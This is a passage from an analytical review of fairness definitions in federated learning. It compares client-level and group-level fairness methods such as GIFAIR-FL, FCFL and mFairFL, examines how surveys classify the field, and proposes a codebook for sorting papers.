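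Detection rates can also be equal across groups but differ between clients. Suppose hospital A detects 72 of its 80 ill patients in group X and 18 of its 20 in group Y, while hospital B detects 48 of 80 and 12 of 20. The rates are 90% for both groups at A and 60% for both at B, so the equal opportunity gap is zero at each hospital and on the pooled data. But hospital B misses 40 ill patients, compared with 10 at hospital A.

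### When the two comparisons coincide

How much a comparison of clients reveals about groups depends on how the groups are spread. Suppose the model detects a share $a$ of ill patients in group X and a share $b$ in group Y, wherever they are treated. If group X makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the ill patients at hospital $k$, the hospital's detection rate is $\pi_k a + (1-\pi_k)b$, and two hospitals differ by

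$$(\pi_i-\pi_j)(a-b)$$

Suppose a model's success rate is 85% for ill patients in group X and 60% for those in group Y. Hospitals with the same mix of these patients will have equal overall rates, however large the gap between groups. If group X makes up 80% of ill patients at one hospital and 20% at another, the hospitals' overall rates differ by 15 points. If one hospital treats only group X and the other only group Y, the rates differ by the full 25 points. In that case, closing the gap between hospitals also closes the gap between groups.

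Phones come close to this last case because most have one owner, who belongs to one sex and one age group. An engineer can get the same effect by sorting clients into clusters by a sensitive attribute and comparing the clusters.

Both comparisons must also use the same measure. Imagine a clinic for women and a clinic for men, each with 100 patients, of whom 50 are ill. At the women's clinic, the model misses 20 ill patients and raises no false alarms. At the men's clinic, it misses no ill patients and raises 20 false alarms. Accuracy is 80% at both, but the model detects 60% of ill women and 100% of ill men.

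### GIFAIR-FL: comparing clusters of clients

Yue, Nouiehed and Al Kontar (2021), in *GIFAIR-FL*, use this overlap. They sort the clients into $d$ groups and penalise differences between the groups' average losses $L_i$:

$$\min_w \; \sum_{k} p_k F_k(w) + \lambda\sum_{i<j}\bigl|L_i(w)-L_j(w)\bigr|$$

The method is one for performance fairness if each client forms its own group, but it compares men with women if clients are grouped by their owners' sex. During training, the penalty raises the weight of clients in groups with high losses and lowers the weight of those in groups with low losses. The adjustment depends on how a group's loss ranks, not on how much it differs from the other groups' losses. With four groups of equal size, for example, the adjustments from highest loss to lowest are in the proportions 3, 1, −1 and −3.

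Yue and colleagues call a model fair to groups when its accuracy varies little between them. They argue that demographic parity and equal opportunity don't apply to federated learning, because it is unclear which outcome is "good" for a device. That makes sense for a keyboard, whose suggestions are neither favourable nor unfavourable, but not for a bank, whose customers know which decision they want.

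In one test, the clients were 25 male and 10 female characters from Shakespeare's plays, and the model had to predict the next letter in a character's lines.

| Method | Accuracy, male roles | Accuracy, female roles | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 73.0% | 40.4% | 32.6 |
| q-FFL | 67.1% | 43.3% | 23.9 |
| Ditto | 74.2% | 45.7% | 28.5 |
| GIFAIR-FL, one shared model | 67.4% | 52.0% | 15.4 |
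| GIFAIR-FL, personalised models | 74.0% | 54.9% | 19.1 |

q-FFL has no information about gender, yet it narrowed the gap by about nine points, because the clients with high losses were mostly the female roles. GIFAIR-FL, which knows each role's gender, narrowed the gap by about 17 points with a shared model.

Yue and colleagues' shared model lost 5.5 points of accuracy on male roles, although they write that helping the worst-served group did not affect the others. Their personalised version improved accuracy on both female and male roles. In a further test, they raised $\lambda$ step by step. Past a certain point, accuracy on female roles stopped rising while accuracy on male roles dropped sharply, which is levelling down in the strict sense.

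They also ran the method with each client as its own group. On handwriting from 500 devices, the standard deviation of accuracy across devices fell from 11.1 points under FedAvg to 5.2, and average accuracy rose from 80.4% to 83.2%. These results come from separate experiments, so they don't show how pursuing one kind of fairness affects the other.

### FCFL: a limit on each hospital's gap

When clients serve mixed populations, a method has to handle the two comparisons separately. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, set a limit on the gap between groups at each client and then do as much as possible for the worst-served client:

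$$\min_w \max_k F_k(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_k(w)\le\epsilon_k \;\text{ for every client } k$$

Here $G_k$ is client $k$'s demographic parity gap and $\epsilon_k$ is the limit on that gap, called a fairness budget. Some model always meets the limits, since a model that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap.

The FCFL algorithm has two stages. In the first, the server checks whether every gap is within its limit. If so, the next step reduces the largest client loss. Otherwise, it reduces the largest excess over a limit without raising the largest loss. The second stage lowers the average loss without raising any client's loss or letting any gap exceed its limit. This stage is meant to prevent needless harm to better-served clients, which can happen when a method optimizes only for the worst-served.

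Cui and colleagues tested FCFL on eICU, a database of intensive-care records, with 11 hospitals as the clients. The model predicted whether a patient would stay longer than a week, and race was the sensitive attribute.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy at worst hospital | Largest gap at any hospital (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgnosticFair | 69.5% | 60.1% | 11.5 |
| FedAvg with a fairness term | 67.6% | 59.3% | 11.0 |
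| FCFL, limit of 10 points | 69.1% | 61.4% | 9.3 |
| FCFL, limit of 5 points | 69.1% | 60.9% | 6.8 |

Tightening the limit reduced the largest gap by 2.5 points. The worst hospital lost half a point of accuracy, and the average stayed the same. The largest gap still exceeded the 5-point limit, so a hospital that adopts such a limit cannot assume it will hold for new patients.

Another test started each hospital's limit at its unconstrained gap and lowered it in steps to a fifth of that. The largest gap fell from 20 points to 5, while accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell from 62% to 60%. Fairer treatment of patients therefore made performance fairness slightly worse, but the two-point loss is small compared with the 15-point reduction in the gap.

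The Adult census data gave a similar result. One client held people with doctorates and the other held everyone else. Without constraints, the equal opportunity gaps between racial groups were 10.5 points at the first client and 18.3 at the second. Limiting the gaps to 5 points lowered accuracy by three points for people with doctorates and two for the rest. Accuracy was already lower for people with doctorates, so the difference between clients grew a little.

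### mFairFL: groups and clients in one method

Su, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-dimensional Fair Federated Learning*, also pursue both aims, but their method, mFairFL, measures group fairness on the pooled data. Each client sends the server its loss, its results for each group and the corresponding gradients. The server raises the penalty for any group whose results stray too far from the overall figure. It then compares the directions in which the clients would move the model and, where two conflict, adjusts one towards the other. It works through the clients from the lowest loss to the highest, so that the combined update conflicts least with the clients with the highest losses.

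Su and colleagues divided three datasets very unevenly among five clients. The results below are for the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The group gap is the difference between a group's rate of favourable predictions and the overall rate. The client gap reflects differences in accuracy between clients, although they give no formula for it. FedFB adjusts the weight of each demographic group, and FedMGDA+ searches for updates that help every client.

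| Method | Aim | Accuracy | Group gap | Client gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with local fairness terms | Groups | 70.6% | 0.224 | 0.232 |
| FairFed | Groups | 75.6% | 0.009 | 0.244 |
| FedFB | Groups | 77.9% | 0.014 | 0.058 |
| FedMGDA+ | Clients | 83.7% | 0.238 | 0.063 |
| mFairFL | Both | 79.2% | 0.012 | 0.036 |

FairFed almost eliminated the group gap but left the client gap slightly larger than local fairness terms did. The same happened on the other two datasets, COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and Bank (data from a telephone marketing campaign). FedFB, however, had small gaps of both kinds even though it has no rule for clients. Improving group fairness can evidently make performance fairness better or worse, depending on the method.

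FedMGDA+ had a small client gap and a large group gap. The comparison doesn't establish that narrowing the client gap widened the group gap, because the FedAvg model in the table had fairness terms and FedMGDA+ did not, and Su and colleagues give no group gap for plain FedAvg.

A test of mFairFL's ordering gives clearer evidence that fairness between groups and fairness between clients can improve together. When Su and colleagues reversed the order, so that the clients with the highest losses no longer had the advantage, both the group gap and the client gap grew on all three datasets. On Adult, the group gap rose from 0.012 to 0.027 and the client gap from 0.036 to 0.064.

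How much accuracy mFairFL loses depends on the method it is compared with. It was 4.5 points less accurate than FedMGDA+ on Adult, 3.9 on COMPAS and 3.0 on Bank, but no less accurate than plain FedAvg on any of the three. Elsewhere in the paper, mFairFL scores 85.3% on Adult instead of 79.2%, while FedMGDA+ has the same score as before. Su and colleagues don't explain the difference. If they left out the group penalty in the second case, the penalty lowers accuracy by about six points.

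More recent papers often address fairness between clients or fairness between groups, but not both. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes the two but works only on group fairness, learning a range of trade-offs between accuracy and group fairness for each client. *FedFACT* (2025) also focuses on groups and balances local against global fairness. Irshaid and colleagues, by contrast, judge FedPCD by the worst-served tenth of clients and the spread between clients. Few of the 121 earlier papers that Taik and colleagues reviewed considered several kinds of fairness at once, and most of those that did were about the effects of privacy techniques.

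### The bank with minority customers

Taik and colleagues give the example of several banks that train a fraud-detection model together. Each bank wants the model to work for it, which is the concern of performance fairness. The banks have different customers, so the model may also treat demographic groups within a bank differently. Because the banks compete, they may want rewards that depend on contribution. Taik and colleagues argue that pursuing one of these aims can undermine the others, and that rewarding contribution may disadvantage banks that serve minority populations.

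They argued this but did not test it. An example with invented numbers shows how it could work. Suppose the server measures contributions on a test set in which 95% of customers belong to the majority. Bank M serves mostly minority customers, and its data raise the model's accuracy for the minority by 10 points. Bank N's data raise accuracy for the majority by 2 points. Bank M's data therefore raise overall accuracy by $0.05\times10=0.5$ points and bank N's by $0.95\times2=1.9$ points, so bank N gets almost four times the credit.

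If the federation rewards clients with better models, bank M gets a worse one and blocks more of its customers' legitimate payments. If bank M then leaves, the federation loses most of its data on minority customers, and the model gets worse for other banks' minority customers too.

The result depends on how the server measures performance. If it instead averaged the two groups' accuracies with equal weight, bank M would get 5 points of credit and bank N would get 1. But the server would then need to know which customers belong to which group.

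The closest experiments give the argument only indirect support. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, studied "Mavericks", clients that hold nearly all the examples of some class, as a clinic specialising in a rare disease would. In their simulations, the server chose 5 of 50 clients per round, and a Maverick held all the images of one type. Its Shapley value was below average early in training and later rose to about the average, although the Maverick had much more data than the other clients. A server that favoured clients with high Shapley values seldom chose the Maverick early on, when its data would have helped most.

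This supports part of Taik and colleagues' argument, since a client with rare and necessary data got a low score. But when there were two or three Mavericks, their scores were close to average almost from the start. Including a Maverick in every round also lowered accuracy in the long run, so some low scores may have been justified. Huang and colleagues count a score as fair if it matches the client's share of the data, which is a questionable standard when some data are more useful than others. Their rare classes were types of image, such as T-shirts, not groups of people.

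Pejo's scores for contributions to demographic parity do concern groups of people. On the Adult data, these scores had rank correlations of −0.16 to 0.00 with contributions to accuracy in four settings, which suggests that the two kinds of contribution are almost unrelated.

However, these correlations may be close to zero because much of the variation in the clients' scores is noise. Pejo left out the first of ten training rounds, and the model's parity on Adult hardly changed after that, so there was little improvement or deterioration to attribute to the clients. The clients were also artificial divisions of one dataset rather than institutions with different populations. A direct test would need banks or hospitals that serve different groups, rewards based on their scores, and a record of how well the rewarded models work for each group.

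### Which definitions can hold together

The table gives a verdict on each pair of definitions. "Independent" means that satisfying one definition neither requires nor rules out the other.

| Pair | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and collaborative | Logically incompatible | When performance must be equal, contributions differ and the reward is a better model |
| Performance and group | Conflict under certain data | For example, when demographic parity costs some clients more accuracy than others |
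| Group and collaborative | Conflict under certain data | When the reward is a better model and low-scoring clients mostly serve one group |
| Performance and participation | Independent | |
| Group and participation | Independent | |
| Collaborative and participation | Independent | Incompatible if the reward is being chosen for training |

Performance and group fairness are logically compatible, because a useless model can satisfy both. A model that decided every loan application by coin toss would be right about half the time at every bank and would approve about half of every group. The two can conflict only when the model must also be accurate, and whether they do depends on the data.

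For example, suppose two banks each have 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y. At bank 1, 60 applicants in each group would repay. At bank 2, 60 in group X would repay but only 30 in group Y. If each bank had to satisfy demographic parity, a perfect model could still be right about everyone at bank 1, but at least 30 of the 200 decisions at bank 2 would be wrong, limiting its accuracy to 85%. The banks could then have equal accuracy only if bank 1's accuracy fell by at least 15 points. Equal opportunity would not create this conflict, since a perfect model would satisfy it at both banks.

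*pFedFair* (2025) proves a related result for demographic parity within each client. Even if the same information about a person calls for the same prediction at every client, the most accurate fair model can differ between clients with different majority groups. When it does, no shared model can be the best for all of them. The paper gives each client a personalised model, which eases the conflict without changing either definition.

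Group and collaborative fairness conflict when clients that receive more accurate models as rewards serve different demographic groups from clients that receive less accurate ones. In the earlier four-hospital example, graded rewards gave hospital 1 an accuracy of 90% and hospital 4 an accuracy of 68%. If hospital 1 treated only group X and hospital 4 only group Y, accuracy would differ by 22 points between the groups at those hospitals. The same rewards would create no difference between groups if both hospitals had the same mix of patients and each hospital's model was equally accurate for both groups. Rewarding hospitals with money instead of more accurate models also avoids the conflict.

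Participation fairness neither implies nor follows from performance or group fairness, but which clients train still affects the resulting model. If rarely available phones belong mostly to one group, giving them more turns to train may improve the model for that group. But the hospitals at the start of this section could all train in every round and still miss 40% of ill patients in group Y.

Giving clients equal turns in training is also compatible with rewarding them for their contributions, as long as the reward is money or a better model. The two conflict in schemes like Lin and colleagues', where the reward is being chosen for training.

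## How published surveys divide the field

Surveys of federated learning set different boundaries between kinds of fairness, and whether two kinds conflict depends on those boundaries. Some surveys also use the same word for different aims, so a count or conclusion from one may not apply to another.

### Seven notions, grouped in two ways

Shi and colleagues found seven notions of fairness in the literature and grouped them in two ways. The first is by stage of training, with "performance fairness" covering notions that apply during model optimisation and "cooperation fairness" covering those that apply to selection or rewards. The second separates notions that compare single clients from those that compare groups.

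| Notion | Aim | By stage | By level | Closest of the four definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance distribution | Uniform performance across clients | Performance | Individual | Performance |
| Good-intent | Lowest loss for the worst-served group | Performance | Group | Performance or group |
| Group | Similar decisions for different groups | Performance | Group | Group |
| Selection | More chances for under-represented clients | Cooperation | Individual | Participation |
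| Contribution | Payoff in proportion to contribution | Cooperation | Individual | Collaborative |
| Regret distribution | Similar regret over unpaid rewards | Cooperation | Individual | Collaborative |
| Expectation | Similar regret throughout the payment period | Cooperation | Individual | Collaborative |

Performance fairness therefore includes group fairness in this scheme, because engineers pursue both while optimising the model. A model can still satisfy one without the other, as in the example of the hypothetical lender that made no mistakes about either group but failed demographic parity.

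"Cooperation fairness" is broader than collaborative fairness. It covers all dealings between the server and the clients that affect whether clients want to join. For example, it includes a rule that guarantees each phone a share of the training rounds, even if the rule ignores contributions.

Shi and colleagues use "individual-level" to refer to a single client, which may be a hospital with thousands of patients. They describe individual-level fairness as similar performance across clients, but only one of the five notions they place at that level fits that description. Contribution fairness, for instance, calls for unequal rewards. Their groups can be demographic, but they can also be classes of examples or sets of clients that joined recently.

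### Divisions into four, five and two

In their October 2025 review, Taik and colleagues divide the field into performance, group, collaborative and participation fairness. Their performance category includes equal performance across clients, better performance for the worst-off clients, and similar results for similar clients. This category overlaps with group fairness because they also allow comparisons of performance between groups of clients. They list GIFAIR-FL under group fairness, for example, although it can serve either aim, depending on how an engineer groups the clients.

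In their survey of group fairness, Salazar and colleagues use the same four categories under slightly different names and add individual fairness, which requires similar outcomes for similar people. For example, two patients with similar medical histories should receive similar predictions even if they attend different hospitals. None of the other four definitions requires this, so a model could detect illness equally often in every group and at every hospital and still give two nearly identical patients different predictions. Individual fairness is hard to check in a federation because someone has to judge how similar two people are when different clients hold their records.

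*Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, a survey from the 2025 IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence, divides fairness methods into only two categories. Performance-oriented methods aim for similar predictive performance across clients. Capability-oriented methods try to reduce differences in clients' ability to contribute, through client selection, resource allocation, and incentives.

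The survey sorts 14 examples into these categories and labels each with a notion of fairness. Judging by the labels, the categories follow technique more than aim. q-FFL is labelled "performance distribution fairness" but listed among the capability-oriented methods, because its formula comes from resource allocation in wireless networks. ShapFed-WA, which uses Shapley values to personalise clients' updates, is labelled "collaborative fairness" but listed among the performance-oriented methods. RBCS-F, the selection method with a guaranteed minimum rate, is also labelled "performance distribution fairness", although its designers did not measure how performance varied between clients. One of the performance-oriented entries, EAB-FL, is an attack that makes a model more biased against a chosen group.

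By the survey's own account, its two categories can overlap. A more awkward problem is that three of the same researchers, Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng, use "performance-oriented" quite differently in their longer survey from the same year. There it describes methods designed for accuracy or speed without regard to individual clients' interests, in contrast to "fairness-oriented" methods. The same label could therefore mean that a paper promotes fairness in the first survey but ignores it in the longer one.

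### Schemes that leave some definitions out

*A Survey on Federated Analytics* (2024) covers systems that calculate statistics from data held by many clients, and it takes its account of fairness from federated learning. It divides fairness into collaboration, model performance and participation, with no category for group fairness. All three categories concern fairness to clients, so they don't cover the unfairness of a model that works equally well at every hospital but misses illness more often in women than in men.

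*Federated Fairness Analytics* argues that a fairness definition should describe symptoms of unfairness, which researchers can measure without knowing how a system works, rather than mechanisms meant to prevent it. It criticises Shi and colleagues' classification for mixing the two and Rafi and colleagues' for including only mechanisms. This criticism is weaker for some notions, such as expectation fairness, which the paper treats as a mechanism even though anyone with a federation's payment records could measure how much clients' regrets differ.

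The paper proposes four notions of its own, which *Benchmarking Mutual Information-based Loss Functions in Federated Learning* (2025) adopts and describes as a complete definition:

- Individual fairness: a client's performance is in proportion to its contribution.
- Protected group fairness: the model treats groups with different sensitive attributes alike.
- Incentive fairness: a client's reward is in proportion to its contribution.
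- Orchestrator fairness: the server achieves its own objective, usually a high average accuracy.

This list includes neither participation fairness nor equal performance. The measure of individual fairness divides each client's accuracy by its contribution, given by its Shapley value, and then applies Jain's index to the results. If two clients have Shapley values of 0.1 and 0.3 and the model is 80% accurate for both, the ratios are 8 and 2.7, and the score is 0.80. Accuracies of 30% and 90% would score a perfect 1. "Individual fairness" is therefore a kind of collaborative fairness here, and it is almost the same as incentive fairness when the reward is the model itself. Orchestrator fairness is close to the ordinary aim of training, so a federation can score well on it while one client gets a bad model.

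The table shows where each scheme puts the four definitions.

| Scheme | Performance | Group | Collaborative | Participation | Additional category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Performance distribution, good-intent | Group, good-intent | Contribution, regret distribution, expectation | Selection | – |
| Taik and colleagues | Performance-centred | Group fairness-inspired | Collaborative | Participation | – |
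| Salazar and colleagues | Performance distribution | Group | Contribution | Selection | Individual |
| *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* | Both categories | Performance-oriented | Both categories | Capability-oriented | – |
| *A Survey on Federated Analytics* | Model performance | None | Collaboration | Participation | – |
| *Federated Fairness Analytics* | None | Protected group | Individual, incentive | None | Orchestrator |

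"Individual fairness" is the term most likely to mislead. Salazar and colleagues apply it to similar people, Taik and colleagues apply it to similar clients, and *Federated Fairness Analytics* applies it to performance in proportion to contribution. "Client fairness" is nearly as misleading. Salazar and colleagues use it for similar performance across clients, whereas both surveys by Mukhtiar and colleagues use "client-level fairness" for equitable participation.

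### The review of 121 papers

Taik and colleagues also counted how often researchers use each definition. They searched DBLP, an online index of computer science publications, for "federated learning" together with "bias" or words beginning with "fair". They took papers published up to December 2024 and included work from networking and economics as well as machine learning. They then excluded:

- comments, abstracts, theses, tutorials, slides and other items that were not research papers;
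- papers that used "bias" in an unrelated sense, as in the statistical trade-off between bias and variance;
- duplicates, including those with different titles;
- papers in predatory venues, and papers behind paywalls that their institutions could not get past.

Taik and colleagues sorted the remaining 121 papers by hand. For each one, they recorded its motivation and any real-world examples, its definition of fairness and whose interests it considered, the stage of training it changed, and the datasets it used. Many papers did not use the names of the four definitions, and some fitted more than one. Papers on privacy or robustness were treated as a separate category where necessary.

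| Category | Share | Nearest number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Group fairness | 34.0% | 41 |
| Performance fairness | 28.0% | 34 |
| Collaborative fairness | 21.6% | 26 |
| Participation fairness | 8.4% | 10 |
| Surveys and other | 8.0% | 10 |

These percentages don't correspond exactly to whole numbers of papers out of 121, but the nearest whole numbers add up to 121. The review mentions 26 papers on collaborative fairness, which fits the 21.6% share, but elsewhere it says that collaborative fairness makes up "almost a third" of the papers. That would be about 40 papers, so the phrase is probably a mistake.

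The shares also depend on how each survey searched for papers. Salazar and colleagues searched Google Scholar for works with "federated" in the title along with a word such as "fair", "bias" or "equal". They found 231 works, of which 216 were articles, and 48 of those articles were specifically about group fairness. The earliest dated from 2020 and the latest from March 2025. Taik and colleagues found a similar number on group fairness, about 41, but these made up 34% of their smaller review, compared with 22% of the articles Salazar and colleagues found. The percentages differ mainly because the searches returned different numbers of papers that weren't about group fairness.

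Both searches can miss papers that describe fairness in other words. Salazar and colleagues' rule would exclude *Agnostic Federated Learning*, which introduced good-intent fairness, because its title contains none of the required words. The rule would also exclude the paper on volatile clients that proposed E3CS, and Procaccia and colleagues' paper on incentives. If papers about selection and incentives are more likely than others to omit "fair" from their titles, such searches will undercount work on participation and collaborative fairness.

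Taik and colleagues name three limits of their review. They looked mainly at horizontal federated learning. Their choice of index and search terms may have restricted which papers they found, although they believe the sample is representative. Sorting the papers required interpretation, so some of the results may be subjective.

### Few tests on realistic data

The review found that fewer than 10% of the papers tested their methods on data from the field the methods were meant for. Most took a standard dataset built for ordinary machine learning and divided it among simulated clients.

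Papers on performance fairness most often cite healthcare as their motivation, aiming to reduce differences between hospitals. But they usually test their methods on handwritten digits or small photographs, and create differences between clients by rotating the images or giving each client only some of the classes. Only five papers use data from a specific field, mostly healthcare.

Papers on group fairness tend to cite finance, justice and healthcare, then use the Adult census data, the COMPAS records or the CelebA celebrity photographs. A few use newer census data divided by US state, which Taik and colleagues consider more realistic. Only one paper was both motivated by a real federated setting and tested on data from that setting. Of the 26 papers on collaborative fairness, five were grounded in real use cases and three more offered motivating examples, but only one ran experiments on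 relevant data.

Those counts come to seven papers, or about 6% of the total, with no separate figure for participation fairness.

Artificial clients let researchers compare methods under controlled conditions and make the clients' data as different as the test requires. But these clients usually differ only in their data. A real clinic with few records may also have slow computers, few technical staff and patients who are sicker than average, and these disadvantages can reinforce one another. A method that copes with missing classes of photographs may not cope with this combination. Taik and colleagues also object to using a rare class of image to represent a disadvantaged group of people, because the test then leaves out the reasons for the disadvantage.

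Taik and colleagues mention two better datasets, folktables, which provides US census data, and FLamby, but consider both limited in scope. *FeDa4Fair* (Corbucci, 2026) presents a library for creating federated datasets in which clients have different biases, including opposite biases on the same attribute. For example, one client's data might favour men and another's might favour women. Its benchmark lets researchers test group fairness methods on the same data, which should make their results easier to compare, but it cannot replace a trial in a working federation.

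### Which stages researchers try to change

A chart in Taik and colleagues' review counts the stages that papers on each definition target. One paper can appear at several stages.

| Stage | Performance | Group | Collaborative | Participation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation and preprocessing | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Client selection | 8 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| Local training | 6 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 29 |
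| Aggregation | 16 | 17 | 9 | 2 | 44 |
| Evaluation | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Additional mechanisms | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 14 |

Taik and colleagues write that research concentrates on aggregation and client selection, but they count more entries for local training than for client selection, largely because of group fairness. Many group fairness methods change both local training and the server's aggregation weights, as FairFed does when clients use local reweighting. Local training and aggregation account for 39 of the 50 entries for group fairness, compared with 22 of 42 for performance fairness, where researchers have tried a wider range of approaches.

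The chart has only 17 entries for the 26 papers on collaborative fairness. It probably undercounts this work because it has no row for rewards, the stage where collaborative fairness mainly applies.

The small number at the top of the table supports Taik and colleagues' complaint that researchers neglect early decisions. If an engineer chooses a network too large for old phones, those phones are excluded before a fair selection rule can apply. A starting model trained on unrepresentative data can also put some clients at a disadvantage from the first round. Changing the weights at aggregation may reduce the resulting gap in accuracy, but it does not remove the cause.

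### Starting from harm

Taik and colleagues suggest that developers identify possible harms before choosing a definition of fairness. At every stage, from formulating the problem to deploying the model, developers would ask who could be harmed, what errors or exclusions could occur, and how these relate to the existing definitions.

For example, hospitals formulating a disease-prediction problem would ask whether one task suits regions with different rates of the disease. When they set a deadline for updates, they would ask which hospitals are likely to miss it. When they evaluate the model, they would ask whether a good average hides bad results for some patients. A fairness definition such as equal accuracy across hospitals addresses only part of the last question.

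The framework names five kinds of harm. The last column gives the definition that comes closest to each.

| Harm | Example | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of service | The model works badly for clients whose data differ from the dominant clients' | Performance |
| Allocative | A credit model excludes people from a region that supplied little data | Group |
| Representational | A language or image model reinforces a stereotype | Group, in part |
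| Privacy | Noise added for privacy lowers accuracy most for clients with little data | Performance |
| Reputational | The server mistakes an honest client with unusual data for an attacker | Participation |

Most of these harms overlap with the four definitions, so the framework does not replace them. It is most useful where a definition does not identify the cause of a problem or the people affected. Equal opportunity, for instance, cannot detect a stereotype in generated text. The privacy row shows why the cause matters. If a client's low accuracy comes from the noise that protects its privacy, giving the client more weight could be the wrong remedy.

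The framework is less helpful when preventing one harm causes another. Excluding a suspicious hospital may protect patients elsewhere from a corrupted model, but if the hospital was honest, excluding it harms its own patients. Taik and colleagues tell developers to ask whether wrongly excluding a client would do more harm than missing an attacker. They provide no way to measure this, and they leave conflicts between definitions to future research. They recommend involving clients, specialists and affected communities in the design, which would at least give patients a say in which risks the hospitals accept.

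### Reviews from 2026

The closest thing to a newer count is a review of healthcare by Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*. They searched several databases in September and October 2025, but included only studies published from 2020 to 2024, so their review ends in the same month as Taik and colleagues'. (*Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* also went online in 2026, but it is the 2025 conference survey again.)

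Mir and colleagues began with 3,047 records and ended with 38 studies that described federated learning in healthcare and discussed its ethics. They give two figures for the number of papers they read in full, 268 and 302, of which only 268 fits the rest of their arithmetic. Fairness came up in 32 of the studies. Their categories overlap:

| Level of fairness | Studies | Share of the 38 |
|---|---|---|
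| Client | 19 | 50% |
| Patient attribute, such as race, age or sex | 22 | 58% |
| Several aims at once | 11 | 29% |
| Combinations of attributes | 4 | 11% |

Client-level fairness here means that the model should work equally well for every institution, so the first two rows correspond to performance and group fairness. Group fairness is slightly ahead, as it was in the review of 121 papers. The scheme has no level for rewards or selection. Mir and colleagues discuss institutions with little computing power under a separate heading, equitable access. A different scheme might have counted some of that work as participation fairness.

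Taik and colleagues found few papers that considered more than one kind of fairness. The 11 studies with several aims seem to contradict this, but Mir and colleagues' main example is a method for keeping performance consistent across all patient subgroups, which could count as group fairness alone under the four definitions. Only four studies considered how characteristics combine, as when a model works acceptably for women and for older patients but badly for older women.

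## How to classify papers in a literature review

Two reviewers can classify the same paper under different definitions if one goes by the abstract's wording and the other by what the algorithm does. The procedure below relies on the algorithm and the results, and records the researchers' own name for their aim in a separate column because such names are unreliable. For example, *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (2021) uses "proportional fairness" for Lyu and colleagues' idea that better contributors should get better models. In PropFair, a method that Carey and Wu describe, the same term means fairness in the relative change of each client's performance, so a reviewer who sorted papers by name would group the two together.

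### What to record for each paper

1. What the method pursues. This appears in the objective, the constraints, or the rule for selecting or paying clients.
2. What the results measure, such as the variance of accuracy across clients or the gap between men and women.
3. The researchers' own label, copied word for word.
4. The equation, table or passage behind each entry, and how confident the reviewer is.

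When Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) classified software engineering papers in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, they kept a similar record of evidence and confidence, and fixed the definitions in their codebook before producing the final labels. If a reviewer changes a definition halfway through, the papers already coded need to be checked again.

### Four questions to ask in order

1. What does the paper compare? It may be decisions about people, the quality of the model, rewards, or selection for training.
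2. Between whom? The comparison may be between clients, or between groups of people with different sensitive attributes.
3. By what rule? The rule may be equality, a floor that nobody should fall below, or proportion to contribution.
4. At which stage? This may be selection, local training, aggregation, evaluation or reward.

If a paper compares clients' chances of being selected, it concerns participation fairness. If it compares demographic groups, it concerns group fairness, whether the comparison is of decisions or of accuracy. If it compares model quality between clients, the label depends on the rule for distributing that quality. The paper concerns performance fairness if the rule is that all clients get equal quality or at least a minimum, and collaborative fairness if quality is proportional to contribution, because a better model is then a reward. A scheme that guarantees every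 hospital 80% accuracy and gives larger contributors a better model uses both rules, so it gets both labels.

The stage seldom changes a paper's label, but checking it prevents the common mistake of assuming that every method that scores clients' contributions concerns collaborative fairness. Many methods calculate such scores. The paper concerns collaborative fairness if the server uses them at the reward stage, but not if it uses them only to weight updates to a model that every client receives, because then no client gets more for contributing more.

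### A one-page codebook

| Definition | Include the paper if | Exclude it if | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | It makes model quality or gains more even across clients, or helps the worst-served client | It only raises average accuracy, or model quality is supposed to follow contribution | Variance of accuracy, worst tenth of clients, loss gaps |
| Group | It compares decisions, errors or losses between groups with different sensitive attributes | Its "groups" are only sets of clients or types of image | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds, loss of the worst-served group |
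| Collaborative | A client's money, model or access to updates depends on its contribution | Contribution scores only weight updates to a model that every client receives | Correlation between contribution and reward |
| Participation | It sets or measures clients' chances of taking part, or makes up for turns they missed | It selects clients only for speed or accuracy | Number of turns per client, Jain's index of turns |

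Five rules go with the table:

- A paper gets a label for each definition that its method pursues or its results measure. For a theoretical paper, proofs take the place of results.
- A definition that appears only as motivation, or as an extension that nobody tests, goes in the notes and gets no label.
- The primary label is the definition that the main results measure. In a tie, it is the rarer definition.
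- Papers on other kinds of fairness, such as similar treatment of similar people, go under "other". Surveys have a category of their own.
- For performance fairness, the reviewer also records whether the rule is equality, help for the worst-off client, or equal gain.

The rule for ties follows Saghi and colleagues, who settled them in favor of a rare category. If the category still turns out to be rare, the tie rule can't be the reason.

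### Five hard cases

The paper by Mohri and colleagues gets a performance label because its agnostic method works with any "domains", and the experiments use domains other than protected groups, such as types of clothing and people with and without doctorates. The paper also introduces fairness in terms of discrimination against protected groups and defines good-intent fairness for protected classes, so a reviewer who read only those parts would choose a group label. The review should therefore note that the paper defines a form of group fairness without testing it. A later paper that ran the same algorithm with men and women as the domains would get a group label.

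Li and colleagues present q-FFL as a way to make accuracy more uniform across devices. Carey and Wu read this as a compromise between egalitarianism and utilitarianism, but disagree with that classification. They place q-FFL between utilitarianism and Rawls's difference principle because its objective ranges from the ordinary average to the worst case. Both classifications are reasonable, since Carey and Wu look at the objective while Li and colleagues look at the variance they want to reduce. Either way, q-FFL gets a performance label in the codebook. The reviewer records "help for the worst-off client" as the rule the method pursues and "equality" as the rule measured in the results.

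Li and colleagues use "groups" and "devices" interchangeably when they discuss earlier work, and say that they are not protecting a specific attribute. The word "group" in a paper is therefore not enough to classify it as a group fairness paper.

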